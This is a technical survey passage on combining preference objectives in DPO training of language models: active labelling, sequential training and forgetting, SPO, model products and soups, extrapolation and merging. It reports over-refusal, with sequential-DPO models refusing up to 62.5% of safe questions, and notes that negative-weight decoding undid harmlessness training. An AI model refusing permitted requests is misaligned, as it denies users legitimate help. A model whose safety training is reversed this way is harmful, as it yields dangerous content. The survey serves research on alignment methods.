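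For each objective, OGC-DPO uses a small add-on to a frozen model to estimate $p_k$, the probability that labelers would prefer A on objective $k$. Let $q = \sigma(z)$ be the corresponding probability implied by the model in training. The DPO gradient for a question, averaged over the unknown label, is $q - p_k$ times a vector that is the same for every objective. OGC-DPO scores each question by multiplying $|q - p_k|$ by a measure of how much the gradient's direction differs from those of earlier questions on the same objective. It picks the highest-scoring question, updates the measure, and repeats until the budget runs out.

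In the earlier 90%/20% pair, if the model currently prefers A with probability 0.7, it is 0.2 away from the helpfulness labelers and 0.5 from the harmlessness labelers, so OGC-DPO would collect a harmlessness label. That label would probably favor B and move the model's probability toward the middle. The rule therefore tends to collect labels for whichever objective the model currently fits worst.

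At $q = 0.55$ both distances are 0.35, and Vu and colleagues prove that at least one distance is always that large on this pair. They take this as a reason to keep conflicting pairs, since the model can never satisfy every objective on them. But $q = 0.55$ also minimizes the equally weighted loss. The distance cannot distinguish conflicts the model has already balanced from those it has not, so only the novelty term stops OGC-DPO from returning to balanced pairs.

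Vu and colleagues ran six rounds of 300 labels each. They compared OGC-DPO with random questions, ActiveDPO and APO. ActiveDPO selects pairs by the novelty of their gradients without regard to objective, and APO selects the most uncertain comparisons. They trained every method with the same clipped update. The table gives the lower of the two average rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
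|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.43 | 1.58 | 1.96 | 6.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.79 | 1.34 | 5.30 | 7.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.54 | 8.42 | 7.64 | 9.13 |

OGC-DPO also had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though the margins were small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. When Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget on the rest, average reward fell in all nine. Reward models both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human labelers. They also don't show whether correcting the gradients helps, because every method used the same update.

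### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

Weighted sums cannot select points in a dent of the front, such as model E in the earlier example. Chen et al. and Vári-Kakas et al. both cite this known limit as part of the motivation for their methods. It applies to language models only if their fronts can have dents.

If the model can represent any probability distribution over answers, every point on the front of average rewards is best for some weights. Randomizing between two models achieves any weighted average of their rewards, so the reachable average rewards form a convex set. The KL penalty does not change this, because the penalty for a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the separate penalties. The penalty also makes the best model for each choice of weights unique.

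Weighted sums of the DPO losses can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off between those losses, provided the model is flexible enough to give any implicit reward to any answer. Each loss is a convex function of the differences in implicit reward, so if one model's implicit rewards are the average of two other models', its loss on every objective is at most the average of theirs. The Pareto front therefore has no inward dents that weighted sums would miss.

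These two fronts differ because weighted-loss DPO averages probabilities, so its models can fall somewhat short of the best average rewards even with a perfectly flexible network and unlimited data. A gradient correction that converges to the same weighted loss has the same shortfall. Any further gap must come from the network's limits or its training, since a finite network may be unable to represent the mixture of two models, and an optimizer may stop at a poor solution.

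RACO does converge to the same weighted loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, for $c < 1$ and a small enough step size, any point to which training converges is a critical point of $\mathcal{L}_w$, meaning that its gradient is zero there. The reason is that the correction is shorter than the weighted gradient, so it can never cancel it, and the weighted loss falls at every step. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most

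$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\eta$ is the step size. The bound is lowest at $c = 0$, which is plain weighted-loss DPO, so the theorem shows that the correction is safe and not that it helps. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from batches.

For a fully flexible model, the weighted loss has no poor critical points. RACO and weighted-loss DPO therefore converge to the same solution, including the reversed ranking in the 99%/30% example, and can differ only in the path they take. The toy example of Chen and colleagues shows how much the path can matter. The table gives the losses after 100 steps and at the optimum, which follows from the averaging result.

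| Method | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Optimum | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

After 100 steps, plain descent has almost reached the optimum. The corrected methods have not, and they look more balanced because they have given up less of the objective with the small weight. All four rows lie on the same front, so the correction has changed the trade-off without improving it. A developer could reach the clipped result with ordinary weighted-loss DPO by setting the weights to about 0.11 and 0.89.

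In a language model, RACO's front could still lie further out for two reasons. The network has many critical points, and a different training path may end at one that gives better answers to new prompts. The correction also changes which pairs have the most influence early in training. If the coefficients $p_i$ are equal, the two gradients on a conflicting pair cancel when $z = 0$, while those on an agreeing pair add up, so the correction mostly reinforces agreeing pairs. This would explain RACO's better margins on held-out summaries. RACO could also be compared with weighted-loss DPO that gives more weight to the pairs on which all labels agree, which would take less compute because it needs no gradient surgery.

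## Training on one preference dataset after another

Weighted-loss DPO and its corrected versions need the data for every objective at the start, which developers often don't have. They may collect safety data months after helpfulness data, or start from a published model that someone else has already trained on preferences. Sequential DPO trains on one dataset and then continues on the next. In theory this produces the same model as training on the weighted reward, but in practice later stages can undo part of what the model learned in earlier ones.

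### What two stages add up to

Suppose the first stage trains on objective 1 with strength $\beta_1$. Its exact optimum $\pi_1$ is the reference model times $\exp(r_1/\beta_1)$, up to the normalizer. The second stage takes $\pi_1$ as its new reference and trains on objective 2 with strength $\beta_2$:

$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\, e^{\,r_2(x,y)/\beta_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

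The exponents add, so swapping the stages changes nothing. Comparing this with the solution for the weighted reward gives the weights and the overall strength:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\beta_i}{1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2}$$

A smaller $\beta_i$ gives objective $i$ more weight. To reach weights $w$ at an overall $\beta$, a developer trains stage $i$ with $\beta_i = \beta/w_i$. Two stages with $\beta_i = 0.1$ give the objectives equal weight, but the overall $\beta$ is 0.05, so the model moves further from the reference than it would in a single run at 0.1.

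If the reference model gives equal probability to A and B in the earlier 90%/20% pair, helpfulness training with $\beta = 1$ raises the odds of A over B to 9 to 1. Harmlessness training, also with $\beta = 1$, then multiplies the odds by 0.25, reducing them to 2.25 to 1. With $\beta = 2$ in both stages, the odds go to 3 to 1 and then to 1.5 to 1, which is the target for equal weights at $\beta = 1$. MODPO with an implicit margin has the same optimum, because its blended reference is the model that a first stage at strength $\beta/(1-w)$ would produce.

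Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove a version for the constrained problem of maximizing helpfulness while keeping average safety above a threshold. Training for helpfulness and then for safety gives the solution, if the safety stage uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the constraint's multiplier. Their method, SACPO, can run the two stages in either order. The proof specifically requires a KL penalty because it uses the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

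All of this assumes that the reference model changes between stages. If the second stage keeps the original reference, its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_2/\beta_2)$, which does not depend on the first objective. In the example, with $\beta_2 = 1$, the odds would end at 1 to 4 whatever the first stage did. The first stage then supplies only a starting point, which affects the final model only if training stops early or the second dataset leaves some answers uncovered.

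### Forgetting between stages

Even with the right reference, the derivation holds only if each stage reaches its optimum, and with one label per pair there may be no finite optimum. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the log-probabilities a 10.7-billion-parameter model gave to the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback. Before training, the preferred answers averaged 38.6 lower. After DPO on the same pairs they averaged 84.4 higher, which Kim and colleagues interpreted as overfitting. At $\beta = 0.1$, the change amounts to an implicit reward gap of about 12, at which labelers would practically never disagree. An objective's influence therefore depends on how long its stage ran as well as on its $\beta$.

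Limited data also causes errors. Wachi and colleagues bound the performance lost to errors in the learned rewards, and this bound grows exponentially with the error divided by $\beta$.

The second dataset may also contain no pairs that cover what the first stage taught. Suppose safety training has taught a model to refuse a harmful request, and a helpfulness dataset then compares a detailed answer to that request with a vague one. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can be equally low whether the model refuses 90% of the time or 10%. As training changes the model's outputs, pairs sampled from the original model also become less representative of them.

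Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make a related point about reinforcement learning on vision-language models. The usual KL penalty measures change on the current task's data rather than on earlier tasks' data, where forgetting occurs. Their method penalizes drift on earlier tasks without replaying the old data. *COPR* (2024) regularizes each new stage towards the optimal policy of earlier stages.

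In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of objectives, in both orders. Each stage used the previous stage's model as the reference. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which the trained model favored the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

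| Dataset and order | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
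| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

On UltraFeedback, where the objectives reward similar answers, training on the second dataset improved performance on the first objective. On HH-RLHF it reduced that performance, although the two datasets share fewer than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with reversed labels. A fully flexible model could learn both datasets without getting worse on either, so the forgetting on HH-RLHF must come from the shared parameters.

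Bhandari and colleagues doubt that the objectives oppose each other directly, because the gradients of the two losses were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen network, and found that the second stage moved these parameters at right angles to their position after the first. This second finding is weak, because the length of the adapters' parameter vector after stage 1 was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, whatever the data. Most of that length probably comes from the random starting values, so the angle shows little about what the model had learned.

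### Sequential Preference Optimization

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add a term to the loss to protect earlier objectives. Their method, SPO, trains on one objective per round. Round $n$ starts from the previous round's model $\pi_{n-1}$ and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_n(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{n-1}) \le H_0, \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)] \ge H_i \;\text{ for } i < n.$$

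The limit $H_0$ restricts how far the model may move, and each threshold $H_i$ is a minimum average reward for an earlier objective. The first round has no earlier objectives, so it is ordinary DPO. For the second round, the solution is

$$\pi_2(y|x) \propto \pi_1(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the importance of protecting objective 1. Solving for $r_2$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss, in which $y^+$ is the answer preferred on objective 2 and $\pi_0$ is the supervised model:

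$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1)\big], \qquad \phi_i = \log\frac{\pi_i(y^+|x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(y^-|x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^-|x)}$$

The quantity $\beta\phi_1$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers on objective 1. It is fixed during the second round, so it acts as a margin, as in MODPO. The gradient weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(\alpha\beta\phi_1 - \beta\phi_2)$. This weight is 0.5 at the start of plain sequential DPO. SPO raises it when both objectives favor the same answer and lowers it when they conflict.

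The thresholds do not appear in the loss. In an exact solution they would determine $\alpha$, but Lou and colleagues mostly fix $\alpha$ at 0.1. They also propose adjusting $\alpha$ during training to keep earlier rewards near a threshold.

Judging by the exact solution, such a small $\alpha$ should hardly matter. Since $\pi_1$ already has $r_1/\beta$ in its exponent, the second-round optimum is $\pi_0\exp\big(((1+\alpha)r_1 + r_2)/\beta\big)$. Plain sequential DPO has the same optimum if its first stage uses strength $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the two objectives are weighted 52% to 48%. After $n$ rounds, objective $i$ has relative weight $1 + (n-i)\alpha$, so four objectives would get 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%.

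The effect can be much larger when the first-round model has memorized its training labels. If that model's implicit reward is 12 lower for a refusal than for a compliant answer, and harmlessness labels prefer the refusal, the factor in the gradient starts at $\sigma(-1.2) = 0.23$ instead of 0.5. The margin therefore shrinks the initial gradient most on the pairs that would reduce helpfulness most.

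Lou and colleagues tested SPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 26,900 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They increased the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by adding refusals as harmless but unhelpful answers, and trained on helpfulness first. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers to each baseline's, on 805 AlpacaEval questions for helpfulness and 300 PKU-SafeRLHF questions for harmlessness.

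| Baseline | 7B, helpfulness | 7B, harmlessness | 13B, helpfulness | 13B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 78.0% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 54.3% |
| DPO on one combined label | 77.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 47.7% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 77.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness alone | 68.6% | 46.3% | 66.3% | 51.0% |
| Safe RLHF (PPO with a safety constraint) | 64.9% | 55.8% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

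SPO kept nearly all the helpfulness of a model trained on helpfulness alone. Sequential DPO did worse on helpfulness than DPO on harmlessness alone. Forgetting can't fully explain this, since a model that completely forgot its first stage should do about as well as one that never had it. The 13-billion-parameter sequential DPO model gave extremely simple, harmless replies. It also did worse on harmlessness, where the score includes language quality and understanding of the user's intent.

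Lou and colleagues then took 7-billion-parameter models trained for two epochs on helpfulness, trained them for five on harmlessness, and asked them 200 safe questions after each epoch. The models trained with sequential DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of the questions, and those trained with SPO refused none. On the unmodified data, with harmlessness first, SPO beat sequential DPO in about 76% of harmlessness comparisons and in 53% to 56% of helpfulness comparisons.

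An artificial test with four objectives separates forgetting from conflict between objectives. Each objective's preferred answers always contained its own marker token, while the other three markers appeared with 10% probability in both preferred and rejected answers. Later rounds therefore did not favor answers without the earlier markers. After four rounds of sequential DPO, 99.7% of answers had the last marker, but only 10.7%, 1.3% and 0% had the first, second and third. With SPO, half the answers contained all four. On four real HelpSteer2 objectives, SPO's advantage was much smaller, with win rates of 55% to 58% on the first three objectives and 49% on the last.

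An independent comparison gives more modest results. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained Llama 3 and Mistral models in sequence for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. SPO's average score was higher than plain DPO's by 1 to 2 points on Llama 3 and 9 to 13 points on Mistral. The gain came mostly from harmlessness, and SPO was less truthful than plain DPO in all four combinations of model and dataset. MODPO matched or beat SPO on Llama 3 and trailed it by about 4.5 points on Mistral.

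### Helpfulness first or safety first

The final scores reported by Bhandari and colleagues fit the theory that order does not matter. For every objective, the two orders ended within 4 percentage points of each other. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness ended at 58.7% or 57.4% and harmlessness at 95.9% or 95.4%, depending on the order. A drop in the first objective's score during the second stage can also fit the theory, because the first stage overshoots the combined optimum, which is a compromise between the objectives.

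Wachi and colleagues also got broadly similar models from both orders. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF and had GPT-4 judge helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers. The clearest gap appeared when safety came first and both stages used $\beta = 0.01$. They suggest that limited model capacity or imperfect optimization caused the gap. Optimization seems the likelier cause, because at that setting a pair with 90% agreement has a target log-odds of 220. Training stops far short of that, and where it stops can depend on the order.

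Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as changing a patient's medication when the request leaves out the dose. Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 72 tasks and tested them on 72 others. To measure persistence, Plaut compared two-stage models with models trained on one objective alone:

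$$\text{Safety persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $(S,H)$ means safety training followed by helpfulness training. On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted through later helpfulness training, while only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted through later safety training. Both orders thus ended near the safe end, as the two-stage formula predicts if safety has the larger reward gaps. Plaut does not rule out the alternative explanation that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

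Safety gains held up much less well in Huang and colleagues' experiments. On Llama 3, DPO on safety alone raised the share of harmless answers to harmful requests from 47% to 90%. After sequential DPO on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, the share was only 52% to 53%.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Plaut's two stages used the same tasks, and Bhandari and colleagues took both PKU-SafeRLHF objectives from one pool of safety-sensitive prompts. General helpfulness datasets contain few harmful requests, so a second stage on such data does little to preserve refusals. Lou and colleagues' result on unmodified data does not fit this explanation, because sequential DPO did badly on harmlessness even though both stages used the same pairs. However, their model had no earlier safety training, whereas Bhandari and colleagues started from a model its developer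 had already aligned.

### Mixing the datasets or training in stages

Mixing the datasets in every batch amounts to weighted-loss DPO, which averages the labelers' probabilities, whereas training in stages adds the rewards. For the 90%/20% pair at $\beta = 1$, equal mixing gives odds of 1.2 to 1 and two stages give 2.25 to 1. Part of that difference comes from the smaller overall $\beta$ of the staged run, so an experiment that sets the same $\beta$ for both methods compares different penalty strengths as well as different ways of combining the datasets.

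Huang and colleagues compared mixed and staged training on Llama 3, using safety prompts from SafeRLHF and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring safe answer with the lowest-scoring unsafe one, or with the lowest-scoring safe one if none was unsafe. With both methods, at least 97.5% of answers to harmful requests were harmless. The helpfulness win rate against the starting model was 53% to 54% with mixed data, but 34% to 46% with staged data, close to the 36% from DPO on safety data alone. Mixing keeps helpfulness pairs in training to the end, so they can counteract safety updates that reduce helpfulness.

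MORA also changes what the second stage contains. It rewrites a harmful prompt to include a benign request as well, and marks a safe, useful answer as preferred over an unsafe one. After helpfulness training on UltraFeedback, the second stage used 10,000 ordinary safety pairs plus up to 5,000 of these examples. The helpfulness win rate rose to as much as 73%, and over 97% of answers to harmful requests stayed harmless. That safety test contains only harmful requests, though, so a model that refused everything would also pass it.

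Two other comparisons are weaker evidence about mixing itself. Lou and colleagues' mixed baseline gives each pair one label that puts harmlessness first and ranks two harmless answers at random. This discards the helpfulness ranking where it would be easiest to use, which may explain SPO's large lead on helpfulness at 7 billion parameters. Plaut's joint training used pairs ranked by the average of the two scores. The results fell on the same trade-off line as the other runs, with no model both safer and more helpful, but the joint training had only 2,093 to 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective.

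Training in stages can also help when there is only one objective. Kim and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 OpenOrca pairs and then on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It averaged 74.3 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.7 for a single run on all the data. Splitting the same data at random gave 72.6, so the gain came from putting the easier dataset first rather than from having two stages.

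*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends applying different methods in sequence, rather than different preference datasets. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then DPO for taste and safety, then reinforcement learning on task success. DPO comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning would otherwise sacrifice politeness or a safety rule for a few points of task completion. This order works only if the effects of DPO survive the final stage, and Luo and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning also makes models lose the effects of earlier training. Developers who use this order therefore need to test safety again after reinforcement learning.

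## Combining models trained separately on each objective

MODPO, weighted-loss DPO and training in stages all require another training run for each new set of weights. Developers can avoid this by training one DPO model per objective, all from the same reference model, and then combining the models. In theory, one way of combining them is exact for every choice of weights. Practical methods approximate it, and they become less accurate as the models move away from the reference.

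### The product of the models

If DPO brings the model for objective $i$ to its exact optimum with strength $\beta$, that model is $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. Raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\sum_i w_i}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right) \;\propto\; \pi_w(y|x).$$

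Because the weights sum to one, the reference model appears exactly once, and the result is the optimal model for the weighted reward. In the earlier 90%/20% pair, with $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, the helpfulness model's odds for A over B are 9 to 1 and the harmlessness model's are 0.25 to 1. With equal weights, the combined odds are the product of their square roots, $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to 1, which matches the target. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the identity for a wider family of penalties that includes KL divergence.

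If the models have different strengths $\beta_i$, the effective weights are proportional to $w_i/\beta_i$. As in staged training, a model that trained longer also has more influence.

The identity may also explain why the front of DPO soups shrank towards the starting model when Li and colleagues trained on data with 90% conflicting pairs. Two exactly opposite rewards cancel at equal weights, so the product is the reference model.

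### Whole answers and single tokens

The product applies to complete answers, so normalizing it means summing over every possible answer. The natural shortcut is to multiply the models' next-token probabilities and normalize at each step, but this gives a different distribution.

Suppose a reply opens with "Sure" or "Sorry", and both models give each opening a 50% chance. The only reply that begins with "Sorry" is a refusal. After "Sure", the helpfulness model gives full instructions 90% of the time and a vague reply 10% of the time, and the harmlessness model does the reverse. With equal weights, the unnormalized product is 0.5 for the refusal and $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.05} = 0.15$ for each of the other two replies, so the exact combination refuses 62.5% of the time. Combining the models token by token produces a refusal 50% of the time, because the models agree on the first token and their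 later disagreement cannot affect it. In general, combining token by token gives too much probability to replies that contain tokens on which the models disagree.

### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), looks for a single good answer instead of sampling from the product. They prove that the answer with the largest product also has the highest probability under the reference model among all answers whose weighted reward passes some threshold. Finding the largest product requires no normalizer, but it would still require a search over all answers, so MOD picks the best token at each step:

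$$y_t = \arg\max_{s}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The reference model drops out because the weights sum to one.

Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect single-objective models by $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any answer's log-probability and $C$ limits the models' KL divergence from the reference model. The bound is reassuring only when the errors are small, and it gives no useful guarantee for models that overfit as badly as the one Kim and colleagues trained.

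*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the same token-level product to predict what training on a new reward would produce. It scores a small set of answers with the new reward, then uses regression to find the weights on existing models that best reproduce the scores. The experiments include 0.6-billion-parameter models trained with DPO on automatically scored qualities such as readability. DPO keeps only the ranking of answers, so every model moves about equally far from the reference regardless of its reward's scale. When the models change in unrelated directions, averaging partly cancels the changes, and the product stays closer to the reference than a model trained directly on the combined reward. *PoEM* corrects for this by scaling up the combined change.

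### DPO soups

DPO soups average the models' parameters instead of their predictions:

$$\theta_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i$$

This approach comes from Rewarded Soups, in which Rame and colleagues trained one model per reward with reinforcement learning and averaged the models' weights. It relies on linear mode connectivity, which they define for several rewards to mean that the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the separate models do on average. They found that this held for 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and in several image and control tasks.

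A neural network is not linear, so averaging parameters need not average behavior. But for small changes from the reference, each log-probability changes almost in proportion to the parameters. The averaged model's log-probabilities are then close to the average of the separate models' log-probabilities, as in MOD, and the normalizers are close to one. Soups, MOD and the exact product therefore agree to first order and differ more as the models move further from the reference.

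Shi and colleagues give a counterexample showing that averaging parameters doesn't always reach the optimum. Three answers have equal probability under the reference model, and each of three objectives rewards a different answer. In their small network, an answer's score is the product of two parameters, so averaging at weight $w_i$ multiplies the score by $w_i^2$. Weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 should give scores of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but the averaged model gives 0, 1/9 and 4/9. No other averaging weights reach the optimum either.

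| | DPO soups | MOD |
|---|---|---|
| What it averages | Parameters | Next-token log-probabilities |
| What the models must share | Architecture and starting point | Tokenizer |
| What must be stored to keep all weights available | One model or adapter per objective | One model or adapter per objective |
| What runs for each token | One merged model | Every single-objective model |

### Results with DPO-trained models

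Shi and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using DPO models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs. MOD generally gave better trade-offs between the two objectives than soups and slightly worse ones than MODPO. They also trained three Mistral-7B models on HelpSteer, stopping early to test the methods on imperfect models, and combined them with equal weights. The table shows reward-model scores on 200 prompts, and the average covers all five HelpSteer attributes.

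| Model | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 67.29 | 41.31 | 45.59 | 59.52 |
| DPO soup | 65.85 | 39.45 | 41.93 | 57.78 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 66.74 | 40.81 | 44.43 | 58.95 |
| DPO on complexity | 65.54 | 40.96 | 44.86 | 58.47 |
| DPO on verbosity | 63.12 | 40.54 | 44.90 | 57.02 |

The soup scored lower on complexity and verbosity than all three of the models averaged to make it, so linear mode connectivity failed here. Because the single-objective models differ little from each other, this is a better test of whether combining them loses quality than of how well the combination handles trade-offs. Shi and colleagues' headline result, a 12.8% gain for MOD over soups, comes from PPO-trained models at equal weights. Soups did better than MOD at three of the ten mixed weightings in that experiment, including the two that put the most weight on helpfulness.

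Because MOD only requires models to share a tokenizer, Shi and colleagues also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter DPO models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the coding score rose from 41.7 for that model alone to 45.1, and the toxicity rate fell from 5% to 0.6%. With equal weights, the coding score was 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models. The product identity does not apply here because the models started from different references.

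MOD also accepts negative weights. With a weight of 3 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, the combined model explained how to set a house on fire, although neither of the two models was trained to be harmful. A developer who releases a harmlessness model alongside its reference therefore gives users a way to reverse the training. The soup with the same weights repeated a single word.

### PEO: going past the single-objective models

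Soups can only interpolate between their ingredients. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, extrapolates beyond them. Post-Training Extrapolation Optimization trains a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with DPO, averages them with weights $\lambda_i$, and then adds further multiples $\phi_i$ of each model's change from the reference, $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref}}$. Since the $\lambda_i$ sum to one, the two steps amount to

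$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i (\lambda_i + \phi_i)\,\Delta_i.$$

Liu searched for the best coefficients on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails prompts. For both Llama models, the best combination was 1.75 times the harmlessness change plus 0.5 times the helpfulness change. The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval, where a higher reward means more helpful answers and a lower cost means less harmful ones.

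| Model | Helpfulness reward | Harm cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | −10.18 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 3.70 | −11.12 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 2.21 | −11.24 |
| DPO soup | 2.83 | −11.02 |
| PEO | 12.06 | −12.24 |

Across four base models and five test sets, PEO beat the soup on both measures in 18 of 20 cases. Liu suggests that extrapolation lets the model escape a local optimum. A simpler explanation is that PEO lets the model move further from the reference. By the product identity, coefficients that sum to 2.25 correspond, to first order, to ordinary weights with $\beta$ divided by 2.25.

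The single-objective models seem to have had plenty of room to improve. Asked how to hide a dead body, the harmlessness model recommended discretion and hiring a professional, and the soup recommended the trunk of a car. PEO's model told the user to contact the authorities. Each DPO model also improved on the supervised model on both measures, so extrapolation amplifies gains common to both. Soups of models trained for longer or with a smaller $\beta$ would be a fairer baseline and would show how much of the gain comes from extrapolation itself. Reward models can also overrate a model extrapolated this far, and Liu used the same two reward models to choose the coefficients and score the results.

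### Merging models or mixing data

Developers who have all the data could instead mix it and train once. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. The researchers used DPO to train one model on general data and another on safety data, then merged them in four ways. Linear merging is the soup method. SLERP interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES drops small parameter changes and those whose sign disagrees with the majority. DARE-TIES first drops some changes at random, then applies TIES. The table shows results across six languages relative to the original Aya model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

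| Method | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing, because SLERP and DARE-TIES beat the 15% mixture on both measures. But the mixture is a weak baseline, since the model trained only on safety data also beat it on both measures. No merge was as safe as that model. The researchers also searched over blending ratios for the merges but tested only one data mixture between the extremes.

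SLERP's lead over the linear merge more likely comes from the blending ratio, which Aakanksha and colleagues let vary across the network for every method except the linear merge. Interpolating along an arc probably contributes little, because two models fine-tuned from the same starting point have almost parallel parameter vectors, and at tiny angles the SLERP formula reduces to a plain average.

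A later paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It compares 12 ways of merging five DPO models, trained on groups of preference datasets, against three ways of mixing the data. The paper's own method, RESM, breaks each layer's parameter change into its main directions, makes the directions from different models perpendicular, and reweights them to reduce the effect of noisy labels. The table shows the average relative gain over the starting model on the three qualities.

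| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixed by simple rules | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Data filtered by Hummer's conflict metric | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| DPO soup | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Plain soups did slightly worse than the best data mixture on both models, and only the more elaborate merges did better. The Llama figures depend heavily on one benchmark, OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 69 but lowered the score on the other safety benchmark from 91.2 to 89.9. As a result, harmlessness accounts for about three quarters of RESM's total gain on Llama, and helpfulness for only 3%.

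### When merging fails

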